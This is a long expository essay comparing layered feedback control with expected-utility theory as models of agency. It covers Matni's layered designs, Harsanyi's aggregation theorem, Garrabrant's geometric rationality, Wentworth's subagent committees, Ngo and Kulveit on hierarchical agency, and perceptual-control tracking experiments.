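Splitting a problem across layers is useful only if the layers have different strengths. Matni and colleagues compare this to travel, where a long journey that combines planes, buses and walking is almost as fast as flying and as precise as walking.

Their second theorem makes part of this exact. Two jobs each require certain quantities to take certain values, and a job's error is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and required values. If the jobs have no quantity in common, both errors can be zero. If they share one quantity that must be 20 for the first job and 16 for the second, setting it to 18 minimises the larger error, and each job has an error of 4. In general, the smallest possible value of the larger error is a quarter of the sum of the squared differences between the two jobs' targets for the quantities they share. It is zero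 if those targets are the same, which is why a system with only one kind of task doesn't need varied layers.

This modest result shows that two jobs interfere only where they depend on the same variable and need it to have different values. It doesn't involve speed or feedback, and neither job sets the other's reference. Minimising the larger error is one way to settle a conflict. A designer could instead minimise a weighted sum of the errors, but the theorem doesn't specify the weights.

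Matni and colleagues put the rigid layers at the bottom and the flexible ones at the top. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, sees rigid lower layers as a drawback of computers. He measures a policy's adaptability by how many further commitments it leaves open, and calls a policy "weak" if it leaves many. His "Law of the Stack" is a theorem that a layer's adaptability is limited by how weak the policy in the layer below is. For example, the robot's planner runs out of possible paths when the feedback layer tracks too loosely.

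Bennett argues that living things adapt efficiently because their cells and organs also adapt, whereas most AI systems run on fixed hardware. He also argues that an upper layer can cause problems by restricting its parts too much. Suppose one cell can follow policies A or B, another B or C, and a third B or D. Together they can follow B. If control from above stops the first cell from following B, the three have no policy in common, although each can still act. The other two may continue with B while the first follows A, which Bennett compares to cancer.

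The law counts options without weighting them by value. When Bennett writes of a layer's "utility", he means its adaptability, so the theorem can't show that an adaptable stack would get better results than a planner with a definite goal. He describes his examples from armies, drone swarms and economies as aids to intuition, not as empirical proof.

A rigid layer may also give the layers around it more options. The computer scientist Ben Recht discusses the example of the internet in a blog post, *Freedom From Choice* (2026). All internet traffic uses a single standard, the Internet Protocol. Because the standard is fixed, engineers can invent new applications above it and new kinds of physical network below it without coordinating with one another. The robot's feedback rule is also fixed, but it can make the robot follow any reasonable path. The upper layers are therefore limited by how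 many different commands the lower ones can carry out, and a layer can carry out many without adapting.

### Slow loops that correct fast ones

In all these designs, a person supplies the top layer's goal. Powers had trouble explaining where an organism's highest references come from, and resorted to random reorganisation. The essayist Gwern offers a more developed answer in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that many systems have a slow outer loop that responds to outcomes that really matter, such as death or bankruptcy, and a fast inner loop that optimises a convenient substitute. The outer loop corrects the inner one when the substitute proves misleading.

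The outer loop can't do the job alone because it gets so little information. A company makes millions of decisions and eventually either goes bankrupt or doesn't. That outcome is one bit of feedback, and it doesn't show which decisions were responsible. Internal measures, such as the number of daily users, arrive much sooner and are easier to connect with particular decisions, but a company can improve them while heading for bankruptcy.

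Gwern's clearest example is a 2018 DeepMind experiment (Jaderberg and colleagues) in which software agents learned to play capture-the-flag in the video game *Quake*. Learning from wins alone would have been extremely slow, so within each match an agent learned from frequent rewards for events such as capturing a flag. But an agent could collect many of these rewards and still lose. The researchers therefore ran a population of 30 agents and periodically replaced the ones that won least with copies of better ones, altering, among other things, how much reward each event gave. In this way, winning shaped what the agents learned to pursue.

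He interprets pain in a similar way. Researchers once made electronic gloves and socks to warn people who can't feel pain, such as some leprosy patients, about heat and pressure. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on. On his account, pain protects people partly because they can't turn it off when it interferes with their plans. This complicates the picture of a stack in which upper layers simply command lower ones, because a signal from the body limits what the planner can do.

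An outer loop doesn't necessarily make a system optimal. Selection improves systems over time only if the successful ones can copy themselves, and Gwern points out that companies can't do this reliably. A new division may have none of its parent's strengths. Bankruptcy removes the worst companies, but he sees little sign that it has made the average company much more efficient over the past 50 years, apart from gains from new technology.

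Apart from the *Quake* agents, most of Gwern's cases are analogies, and his theory of pain is speculative. But they show that a global objective can also exist as an outside filter, without anyone inside the system calculating it. A company can go bankrupt, for example, even if nobody in it calculates its chance of survival. A loop that has survived such a filter may still pursue only its own substitute goal, and keep pursuing it after the world has changed.

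### Where the global objective is

A supporter of expected utility can say that the global objective is the system's real goal and that the layers approximate it. The network is good evidence for this, because if the second computer's utility changes from 3·log x to log x, both rates move to 5, as the global problem predicts, without anyone redesigning anything. The objective also explains why the link has a price.

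A supporter of layered control can answer that the objective exists only in the designer's notes, since no part of the network adds up the two utilities. One problem can be split in several ways, so knowing the objective doesn't reveal which layers a system has. A system may also keep its layers after they have stopped serving the objective. Suppose the robot's wheels wear down and it strays from its path by 0.07 instead of 0.05. Solving the global problem would now give a wider margin, but a planner with the old margin built in will keep using it, and the robot may roll off the edge of the floor. Someone who knows the layers can predict this, while someone who knows only the objective would expect the robot to stay further from the edge.

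For the robot, each side is partly right. The decision layer stores the designer's specification and uses it whenever it makes a new plan, so the specification is in the robot as well as in the designer's notes. But no part of the robot contains the overall synthesis problem, which combines the specification with the full physics of the robot.

That goal is a specification that the robot's history either satisfies or doesn't, not a utility function. The overall problem, as first written, has no penalties. The designer adds them later, with a penalty for jerky paths in the planner's problem and one for tracking errors in the feedback layer's. These penalties help in finding a solution, and aren't parts of a total value that the robot is meant to maximise.

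One could still assign a utility of 1 to every history that satisfies the specification and 0 to the rest. All successful policies would then tie. But if the robot's movements are uncertain, there may be no policy that is sure to succeed. Choosing the policy most likely to succeed is then the same as maximising the expected value of this utility function. A designer could instead guard against the worst disturbance within some range. Expected utility is easy to avoid here partly because Matni and colleagues leave random noise and modelling errors out of the derivation, as they acknowledge.

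They also concede that their method doesn't determine how many layers there should be or what information the layers should exchange. The designer still has to choose which conditions to relax and how to bridge the gaps, which they admit is still partly an "art". So the derivation shows that one can get from a global problem to a familiar three-layer design, but not that the problem requires that design.

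Recht is more sceptical about starting from a global objective. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he attacks the idea that optimal control is a universal model of decision-making that needs only the right cost function and Bayesian updating. Most problems with more than a few stages are too hard to solve exactly, and someone who approximates can't be sure they are still solving the original problem. If a supposed superintelligent optimiser has to approximate, he writes, what it is actually doing is "anyone's guess". He adds that designers who only minimise cost get something cheap and fragile, because they have to write everything they care about into the problem, and that robustness comes from years of simulation and trials.

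Recht accepts a smaller role for optimisation. An engineer with several interacting feedback loops may have dozens of gains to tune, and it is easier to choose the weights in one cost function and calculate the gains from them. In another post from the same lecture course, he calls optimal control "merely one tool in the toolbox".

"Anyone's guess" is too strong, because some of these systems do have guarantees. A short proof shows that the two computers on the link solve the global problem without having access to it, and Theorem 1 guarantees a robot's safety without an exact solution. But Recht is right that such guarantees have to be established case by case. Calling a system an approximate optimiser is not very informative unless we specify how good the approximation is and under what conditions.

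In *Freedom From Choice*, Recht also suggests that engineers use layers partly so that many people can work on one machine without getting in each other's way. Matni and colleagues open with the Apollo spacecraft, which had separate systems for guidance, navigation and control. Recht observes that Apollo also needed huge teams, and that diagrams of computer architecture look like company organisation charts. He therefore disagrees with Doyle about biology, where he thinks people tend to project the technology of their day onto living things. No team of engineers had to divide up the work of building a nervous system, so the success of layered machines is weak evidence that animals have the same layers. The case for layers in animals needs evidence from animals, such as the difference between the few thick, fast fibres that carry balance signals and the million or so thin ones in the optic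 nerve.

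## Whether layers with their own goals add up to one utility function

The wheeled robot's layers serve one specification because engineers derived them from it. Layers that evolved or learned separately may have references that no state of the world can satisfy at once. Whether such a system still behaves as though it had a single utility function depends on how conflicts between its layers are resolved.

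### Two loops and one variable

Suppose two feedback loops, each with a gain of 50, act on the same variable x. The first has a reference of 10 and the second a reference of 20. If x is the sum of their outputs, then

x = 50(10 − x) + 50(20 − x)

and x settles at 1500/101, or about 14.9. The value that minimises the sum of the squared errors, (x − 10)² + (x − 20)², is 15. An observer who recorded only x could easily conclude that one agent was pursuing both goals and had found a sensible compromise. The right-hand side of the equation even simplifies to 100(15 − x), which describes a single loop with a gain of 100 and a reference of 15.

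The outputs are very different, though. The single loop would hold x at 14.9 with an output of 14.9. In the pair, the first loop outputs −243 and the second +257, and these mostly cancel out.

The waste matters once the loops reach their output limits. Suppose neither can produce more than 200 in either direction, and an outside disturbance adds d to x. When d is between 14 and 16, the first loop is stuck at −200 and the second at +200, so x equals d. If the disturbance rises from 14 to 16, x rises with it because neither loop can respond. Without the caps, x would have moved by only 0.02. Both loops are at full output but correct none of the disturbance, while a single loop with a reference of 15 and the same cap would have almost all its output in reserve.

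Two expected-utility maximisers could end up in the same deadlock. If each loop has the utility function −(r − x)² − o²/50, which penalises its own error and effort, each output in the deadlock is the best response to the other, and the utilities are about −1,200 and −1,350. If the loops produced about 7.5 each instead, x would still be 14.9, but the utilities would be −25 and −27. An agent that maximised the sum of the two utilities would choose this second arrangement.

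A summed utility function also has fixed weights, whereas in the conflict each goal's weight is the gain of its loop. If the second loop's gain doubles to 100, x rises to 16.6 and the outputs grow in magnitude to −328 and +344.

### When the whole must be a sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about societies that also applies to an agent made of parts. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives it with very little mathematics. The theorem assumes that the preferences of each part and of the whole satisfy the expected-utility axioms. It also assumes that the whole respects unanimity: if every part likes one prospect at least as much as another, so does the whole, and if some part also strictly prefers it, the whole strictly prefers it too. The whole's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utility functions.

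In their example, Ann and Bob each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best, with a utility of 1, and coconuts least, with a utility of 0. An apple is worth a to Ann and a strawberry is worth s to Bob. On the joint scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. Let w be the joint utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v the joint utility of the reverse. Now compare two coin tosses:

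- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each person has the same chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and by unanimity the whole is indifferent too. If x is the joint utility of the apple and strawberry together, the first toss has an expected utility of x/2. For Ann, an apple is as good as a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise, so an apple for her and a coconut for Bob have a joint utility of a·w. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann have a joint utility of s·v. The second toss therefore has an expected utility of (a·w + s·v)/2. Since the whole is indifferent, the two expected utilities are equal, so x = a·w + s·v.

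The pair of loops, capped or uncapped, fails the unanimity assumption if effort counts, because both loops would do better by sharing the work. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the pair has a summed utility function, even though x ends up almost exactly at the value that would maximise such a sum.

Harsanyi's proof also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) explains that the result doesn't carry over to Savage's framework, where individuals may have different ones. Suppose that either food or water, but not both, lies beyond a hill. The part of an animal that handles hunger is 90% sure there is food, and the part that handles thirst is 90% sure there is water. Each values finding what it seeks at 10 and the walk at −6, so each expects to gain 3 and prefers to go. But whatever single probability the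 whole animal gives to food, the two expected utilities add up to 10 − 12 = −2, so it can't maximise their sum and also do what both parts prefer.

This is a serious problem for layered systems because their layers are designed to use different information. The planner doesn't use the robot's heading and the feedback layer doesn't use the robot's task, so there is little reason to expect such layers to share beliefs.

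Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to using a weighted sum of utilities in *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (March 2025). Suppose two parties are dividing a cake and each values a slice in proportion to its size. If the first party's utility has a weight of 0.6 and the second's 0.4, every crumb moved to the first party raises the total, so the first party gets the whole cake. With equal weights, every division has the same total. No choice of weights therefore makes an even split better than every other division.

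The example depends on utilities being linear in cake. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, maximising the sum will usually divide the cake, just as it divided the link between the two computers. But some things can't be divided, such as a couple's choice of where to live.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant discusses such a couple in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. His rule calculates each party's expected utility for each option, then takes the geometric mean across the parties. For two parties with equal weight, this ranks options by the product of the parties' expected utilities. The rule gives each party half of the cake.

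Alice prefers Atlanta to Boston, and Bob prefers Boston to Atlanta somewhat more strongly. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like moving there far more than moving to either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. The couple will move to California if he gets the job, and they are choosing a fallback in case he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but suppose Alice values Atlanta at 4 and the other two places at 2, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 4 and California at 10.

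| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 19.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 17.6 |

If the couple maximise the product of their expected utilities, they prefer Boston when California was never an option, but choose Atlanta as their fallback when they will probably move to California. Bob does so well in California that it seems fair for Alice to have her way if they don't go. This violates the independence axiom, because mixing the same chance of California into both options reverses the preference. Maximising the sum of their expected utilities favours Boston in both cases.

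Somebody might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they are keeping to a policy that was fair across all the possible outcomes, including those that didn't happen. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable. Gustafsson would object that California is no longer available and so should no longer affect the choice. That objection is stronger here than it was for agents with incomplete preferences, because Bob would be happier in Boston.

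Critics of Garrabrant's example pointed out that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant answered that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for such payments to work well. Another critic suggested counting "Boston after losing the California job" as a different outcome from "Boston", so that one utility function fits all the couple's choices. This works, but the axioms then rule out almost no choices, as with the taxi passenger's cities.

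In expected-utility theory, adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it can change which option has the larger product. If we add 10 to all of Bob's utilities, Atlanta scores 44 and Boston 28, so the couple now prefer Atlanta even without the job. The rule therefore needs a meaningful zero for each party, such as how well that party would do if the parties failed to agree, and their preferences over gambles don't determine one.

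Parties with conflicting goals can sometimes reach a fair agreement by tossing a coin. Suppose two AIs with incompatible goals want to merge, but each would refuse a merger that just pursued the more achievable goal. They could toss a coin and build a machine that maximises the winner's utility function. The machine would satisfy every axiom of expected-utility theory, although the AIs' joint preference for tossing the coin over settling on either goal violates the independence axiom.

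### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth's original defence of incomplete preferences, *Why Subagents?*, models an agent that has them as a committee of subagents. In one example, two members are choosing a pizza, and both must agree to any change. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They would agree to add either topping to a plain cheese pizza, and then to add the other. But they would never agree to swap one topping for the other, so the committee keeps whichever it has, without any hidden preference between them.

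Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Each member ranks the options along one dimension, and the committee prefers B to A when every member ranks B higher. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed, which is 2 in the pizza example.

The capped loops resemble such a committee. Between 14 and 16 they let x go wherever a disturbance pushes it, and outside that range they push it back. But a committee can leave things as they are without effort, whereas the loops use 400 units of effort between them.

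The essay applies the idea to financial markets. Traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so a market can't prefer one distribution of wealth to another. Past trades change who is rich, which affects what the market as a whole will buy later, even at the same prices. A single utility function over visible holdings can't capture this effect. Wentworth proposed that people are similar, with many subagents negotiating over what the person does.

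The result is weaker evidence for subagents than it may seem, because any acyclic preferences can be modelled as those of some committee, whether or not the agent contains subagents. An agent might also fail to compare two options because it lacks information or time. Commenters noted that the examples depend mostly on the unanimity rule, and Wentworth largely agreed.

### The cost of internal conflict

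In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth reversed his position, arguing that vetoes waste opportunities. In his new example, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. With some probability, John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability, David gives up his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the two probabilities so that anchovy is as likely as before. The only effect is that they sometimes end up with pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents will keep signing such contracts until no more gains are available,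 and that they then form a single utility maximiser. They challenge economists who think that real markets have no single utility function, arguing that if this were true, somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

This is the best argument that layers with separate goals should eventually merge. If the two loops both aimed for 15, their combined effort would fall from 500 units to about 15.

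But the contract has demanding conditions. John and David need the same beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help with this. John and David must also look far ahead when they sign, even though they don't look ahead at all when they trade. The essay answers that a designer or evolution could do the planning for them. Incomplete preferences also don't always lead to waste, as Petersen's proof showed.

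Feedback loops have a more basic difficulty, because a loop that senses only x cannot negotiate. Something else would have to detect the wasted effort and change the references. In a layered system, this could be a higher loop that senses both outputs and moves the two references towards each other. The higher loop would need sensors and time, so it may not be worth adding if the lower loops rarely conflict, say for a minute a year.

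### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's essay proposes coalitional agency, a way for subagents to cooperate without becoming one maximiser. The subagents use markets to make predictions, auctions to choose actions and votes to decide on values. In the market, they would bet on what will happen, and the prices would serve as the agent's probabilities. An auction might sell control of the next hour. If hunger bids 8, tiredness bids 5 and the winner pays the second-highest bid, neither gains by misstating what the hour is worth to it. If the agent instead maximised a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, a subagent could get more influence by exaggerating its own.

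Active inference treats goals as predictions, but Ngo thinks it lacks an account of bargaining between them, and he was partly trying to supply one. Two forecasts of rain disagree about a fact, so a forecaster can weight each by its past accuracy. But if hunger predicts a meal and tiredness predicts sleep, neither prediction is more accurate than the other. The agent needs a compromise, such as eating first and then going to bed.

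*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) formalises part of this picture. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Logarithmic pooling combines the subagents by taking a weighted average of their utilities and converting the result back into probabilities. A subagent benefits from pooling if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

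Two subagents with different distributions provably can't both benefit when there are only two possible outcomes, but with three or more outcomes, every member of a coalition can benefit. If the subagents instead average their probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen one decide, they can never all benefit. For some groups, no choice of weights makes everyone better off.

For example, suppose one subagent assigns a probability of 70% to dinner with friends, 29.9% to a run and 0.1% to reading, and another swaps the figures for running and reading. With equal weights, the pooled distribution is 95% for dinner and about 2.4% each for running and reading. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53.

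However, either subagent could have got −0.36 alone by choosing dinner. The coalition helps them only because the model assumes that a subagent acting alone picks outcomes at random from its own distribution. The weights come from outside the model, so the subagents do not bargain. Since the pooled agent's utility is a weighted sum, the theorems are closer to Harsanyi's account than to Ngo's auctions and votes.

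### Goals as models

In his later essay *On Goal-Models*, Ngo questions whether goals are utility functions. He suggests that a goal is the same sort of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Utility functions are "global but shallow" because they score every possible state of the world, usually by a few simple features such as how much people consume. Goal-models are "local but deep". An architect may know in detail how the parts of an ideal cathedral fit together, but be unable to say how much higher the chance of getting one flawed cathedral would have to be to make it as good a prospect as another.

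This brings Ngo close to layered control. He compares the architect to a rocket that keeps checking its course and correcting it, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This kind of steering works best near the goal. A school pupil who hopes to run a major company must first choose between very different plans, and will want to know how likely each is to succeed. Choosing plans therefore seems to be an outer process that contains the control process.

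Ngo then adds another control process outside the choice of plans. People see themselves as, for example, honest or successful, and choose goals and plans that maintain these identities. The identities resemble the references Powers placed near the top of his hierarchy. When a commenter asked where identities come from, Ngo answered that new ones fit earlier ones, and that the earliest grew out of whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded. This account is more specific than random reorganisation, but it also gives reward, which is much like utility, a part in forming the original references.

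Ngo describes the idea as "fairly inchoate" and admits that he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. His objection to precise tradeoffs is also weaker than it looks, because an architect with a limited budget has to choose between a taller spire and better glass. Many such choices would reveal at least some of the rates at which the architect trades one goal for another.

### Agents made of agents

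People can treat companies, states and bodies as agents, and their parts as agents too. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that there is no good mathematical theory of such systems. He wants one that represents the whole and its parts as the same type of object, with goals and beliefs at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not do this, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts, and perhaps what it would mean for the whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a lot informally but had no common mathematics.

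A higher-level agent in Kulveit's hierarchy is the whole that its parts make up, whereas an upper loop in layered control is a separate part that sets references for other parts. A higher-level agent needn't be powerful. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is a higher-level agent than its members, though a weak one.

Simple feedback loops meet his first requirement surprisingly well, because the two conflicting loops add up to another loop of the same type. But they have no beliefs or goals about each other, and if their outputs are capped, they no longer combine so simply.

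One critic replied that a single human mind is a poor example, because the idea of a mind made of many agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The critic also doubted that one formalism could cover such complex systems, which researchers usually study with a mixture of tools. Kulveit answered that mathematics is worth the effort when people want to specify how an AI's values should change. An AI trained hard on an informal word such as "honesty" may come to satisfy its own distorted version of the word, and a formal definition would make this less likely.

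Another researcher responded with a toy model in which a decision shows intent if it is the unique best choice under some utility function over outcomes and some set of beliefs. The same test applies to a group if we treat its members' decisions as one joint decision. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each may show intent individually, because tossing is the best choice for an agent that wants to match the other but believes the other will always do the opposite of any definite choice. Jointly, the two tosses show no intent, because their expected utility is the average of the utilities of the four possible results, so choosing the best of those results directly would be at least as good.

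In the toy model, whether the two loops together show intent depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is only the value of x, each loop can show intent when the other's output is taken as given. With the second loop's output at 257, only an output of −243 from the first puts x at 14.9. The pair doesn't show intent, because many other pairs of outputs would give the same x. If the outcome also includes effort, the pair does show intent, but only with an odd utility function that values those two opposing outputs for their own sake. The toy model doesn't rule out such utility functions, and its author considers it extremely simplistic.

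## Experiments on tracking, reaching and catching

Movement is convenient for comparing the two models because a computer can record what a person sees and does many times a second and add disturbances of known size. Supporters of feedback loops have mostly studied tracking, in which a person keeps a cursor on a target, while supporters of optimal control have mostly studied reaching. Both groups have modelled how people catch a ball, and their models predict similar running paths.

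### What a person is controlling

Powers's push on the soldier's arm is an example of what he called the test for the controlled variable. In the tracking version, a person moves a handle while a computer adds a disturbance, so that the cursor's position is the sum of the two. The experimenter works out how much the cursor would wander if nobody resisted the disturbance, and compares this with how much it does wander. Powers expressed the result as a stability factor,

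S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

S is about 0 for a variable that nobody controls. If S is −9, the cursor strays only a tenth as far as the disturbance alone would take it. A loop like the thermostat's, which divides the effect of a steady disturbance by 1 + G, has an S of −G.

*An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (Parker, 2018) reviews the tracking experiments in this tradition. In the earliest, from 1978, Powers was the only participant. He kept the cursor on the target, then at a fixed distance from it, and then alternately 2 cm above and below it. S ranged from −4 to −9. He also used a screen with four cursors, each with its own disturbance. One handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. When he chose one cursor to hold steady, its S was again in this range, while an uncontrolled cursor's was between −1 and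 1. An observer could therefore tell from the record which cursor he had chosen.

In two of the studies, the handle's movements had almost no correlation with the position of the cursor (between 0 and 0.1) but a correlation of about −0.98 with the disturbance, which the person couldn't see. This is odd if people respond to what they see, because they see the cursor. An article in The Psychologist lists this missing relationship between input and output as the first prediction of perceptual control theory. This result is strong evidence against stimulus-response psychology, but any controller that cancels disturbances well, including one that minimises a cost, will produce the same pattern.

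Richard Marken, a psychologist who developed Powers's methods, extended the test to relationships between cursors. In a 1986 study, six people used two game paddles to move two of three cursors, while the third moved by itself. They had to keep the gaps between the cursors constant. S was about −11 for each gap but only about −1 for the positions of the two cursors they could move. Marken's model had two upper loops that sensed the gaps and set references for two lower loops, which sensed the cursors' positions. The model's cursor movements correlated 0.98 with the participants'.

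The test can also distinguish between two control loops that produce similar behaviour in an ordinary task. Somebody who keeps a cursor level with a target might be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line that joins them. Moving the cursor's track further sideways from the target's changes the angle but not the vertical distance. When Marken did this with two participants, both tracked less accurately as the separation grew. A model that controlled the angle reproduced the decline almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), while one that controlled the distance did much worse (R² = 0.51). Marken could make the distance model fit if it did not respond to errors below a threshold, but he had to choose a new threshold for each separation.

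Animals can pass the test as well. Parker describes a study of rats protecting a food pellet from other rats. The defending rat's dodges look complicated, but they keep the distance between the two animals roughly constant whatever the thief does.

### How well the loops fit

The journal version of the review, *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020), covers 13 studies with 53 participants. It finds evidence that people track to their own references and act against disturbances, and that hierarchical models can simulate complex tracking. But no study modelled reorganisation (Powers's account of learning), and researchers have tested the models in only a narrow range of conditions.

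Six studies reported correlations of 0.96 to 0.999 between the model's cursor and the person's. But a practised person and any competent model will both stay close to the target, so they will be close to each other even if they work quite differently. Parker makes this criticism himself. He adds that most studies measured the fit on the same runs they had used to set the model's parameters, and that in five studies the only participant was one of the authors.

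Parker and his colleagues ran a more careful test in 2017. Twenty adults tracked an irregular target for 45 one-minute runs, 30 in one session and 15 at least a week later. The researchers estimated each person's gain, delay, damping and reference from the first 15 runs and used them to forecast the rest. The estimates stayed much the same between sessions, and each person's own model forecast their movements better than models fitted to other people did. This was a fair test of the feedback loop because the forecasts were for runs that had not been used to fit the models. An optimal controller with noise and effort settings for each person might have done as well, but nobody tested one.

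Three earlier studies compared a feedback loop with much weaker rivals, "open-loop" models in which the target's movement directly causes the hand's. In one, the loop kept tracking when the target became irregular and when the computer disturbed the cursor, while the open-loop models failed. In another, the computer suddenly reversed the effect of the handle, and participants moved the cursor away from the target for about half a second before reversing their own movements. Neither an open-loop model nor a simple feedback loop can explain this recovery, since the simple loop's corrections would keep increasing the error. The model that matched the participants had a second level, which detected the reversal and changed the sign of the loop's gain.

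An open-loop model did better than the feedback loop in only one condition, where the target moved regularly and nothing disturbed the cursor. The open-loop model could move with the target, while the feedback loop reacted to each movement after it had happened.

In 1989 Powers moved a cursor in a pattern of his own choosing, then used the record to calculate the reference that a control loop would have needed at each moment. A loop with this changing reference reproduced the movements with a correlation of 0.998. This is one of the best fits in the review but also one of the least informative, because a reference that can change freely at every moment can fit almost any movement, much as a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour.

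There is less evidence for the hierarchy itself. Only two of the 13 studies used a hierarchical model, and neither compared it with a flat controller that could do the same task. Reaction times provide a different kind of evidence, because if upper loops are slower, people should take longer to correct disturbances to more abstract variables. Parker cites an experiment in which people controlled three different aspects of one display by pressing a key, and the more abstract aspects did take longer. However, a planner would probably also take longer to work out a more complicated fact about the display.

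### Delay and prediction

Visually guided hand movements have a delay of at least 100 milliseconds. When people use a cursor to track a target that moves irregularly, the cursor lags by about 180 to 200 milliseconds. When the target moves back and forth in a regular wave, the lag shrinks and can disappear. A feedback loop that senses only the current gap between cursor and target can't do this. If the target is moving at 10 cm per second and the loop's information is 150 milliseconds old, it steers the cursor towards a point 1.5 cm behind the target.

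Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, compared a plain position-control loop with a version that extrapolates the target's movement. The extrapolating loop estimates where the target is now from where it was and how fast it was moving, then closes the gap between this estimate and the cursor. They fitted both models to 28 people's tracking, with the delay fixed at each of 60 values in turn. For regular targets, the extrapolating loop fitted better whenever the delay was longer than 120 milliseconds. For irregular targets, it fitted better only when the delay was longer than 300 milliseconds, which is longer than the delay usually seen in people's tracking. They conclude that people extrapolate for regular targets and use plain position control for irregular ones, and that neither requires a predictive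 model of the world.

The extrapolating loop does predict, but only a fraction of a second ahead and on the assumption that the target's speed stays the same. People must do more than this. Parker and colleagues themselves cite a study in which people tracked a repeated stretch of an irregular pattern more accurately than a new stretch, even if they hadn't noticed the repetition, which takes some memory of the pattern. People can also keep following a regular target for a while after it disappears from view, although their timing drifts.

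Optimal control can explain why people would extrapolate for one kind of target and not the other, because past speed is a poor guide to where an irregular target will be. To produce the same difference, a layered controller would need an upper level that could recognise the kind of target and adjust the lower loop.

The brain has many connections that could carry predictions. Far more nerve fibres run from the primary visual cortex back to the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, than run the other way. Signals about the body's own movements also appear in visual areas. Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception–action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, use a mathematical model to explain what such backward signals might do.

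Suppose that a tracking error is multiplied by a at each step, and that the controller senses it one step late. A controller that multiplies this old error by a fixed gain will keep correcting errors that its previous action has already reduced. If a is 2 or more, no gain can keep the error within bounds. The controller of Li and colleagues also sends a signal backwards, which cancels the predictable part of the incoming signal, including the effects of its own actions. What remains is the latest disturbance, and the controller can respond to that alone. When a is 1.5 and the disturbances have a variance of 1, the average squared error is 3.25 with internal feedback. Without it, the best fixed gain leaves an error of about 8.6. (Both figures are arithmetic on the model.)

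This work consists of a proof and simulations, so it can't show that the visual cortex performs this subtraction. It does show that the same anatomy can have more than one interpretation. In Powers's hierarchy, the signals from upper levels to lower ones carry references. In Li and colleagues' model, the backward signals carry predictions, which the controller needs because it minimises a cost. To find out which interpretation is right, an experimenter would have to alter one of these signals. The hand should settle somewhere new if the signal carries a reference, but if it carries a prediction, the person should misjudge what the target has done and then correct the mistake.

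### Bumps and bends

In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied how people handle two kinds of disturbance. Four people used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen, in a game loosely based on mountain biking. The trail switched between left and right at irregular intervals, but the players could see the bends coming. A motor produced "bumps" by twisting the wheel for half a second without warning. The players faced bumps alone, bends alone, and then both together.

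According to their theory, a fast reflex handles the bumps, a slower planning layer handles the bends, and the errors of the two layers add up. The summed errors from the first two conditions correlated at 0.57 with the error when the players faced both, and a t-test found no significant difference between them. This is modest support, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variance, and failing to find a difference with four players doesn't show that there is none.

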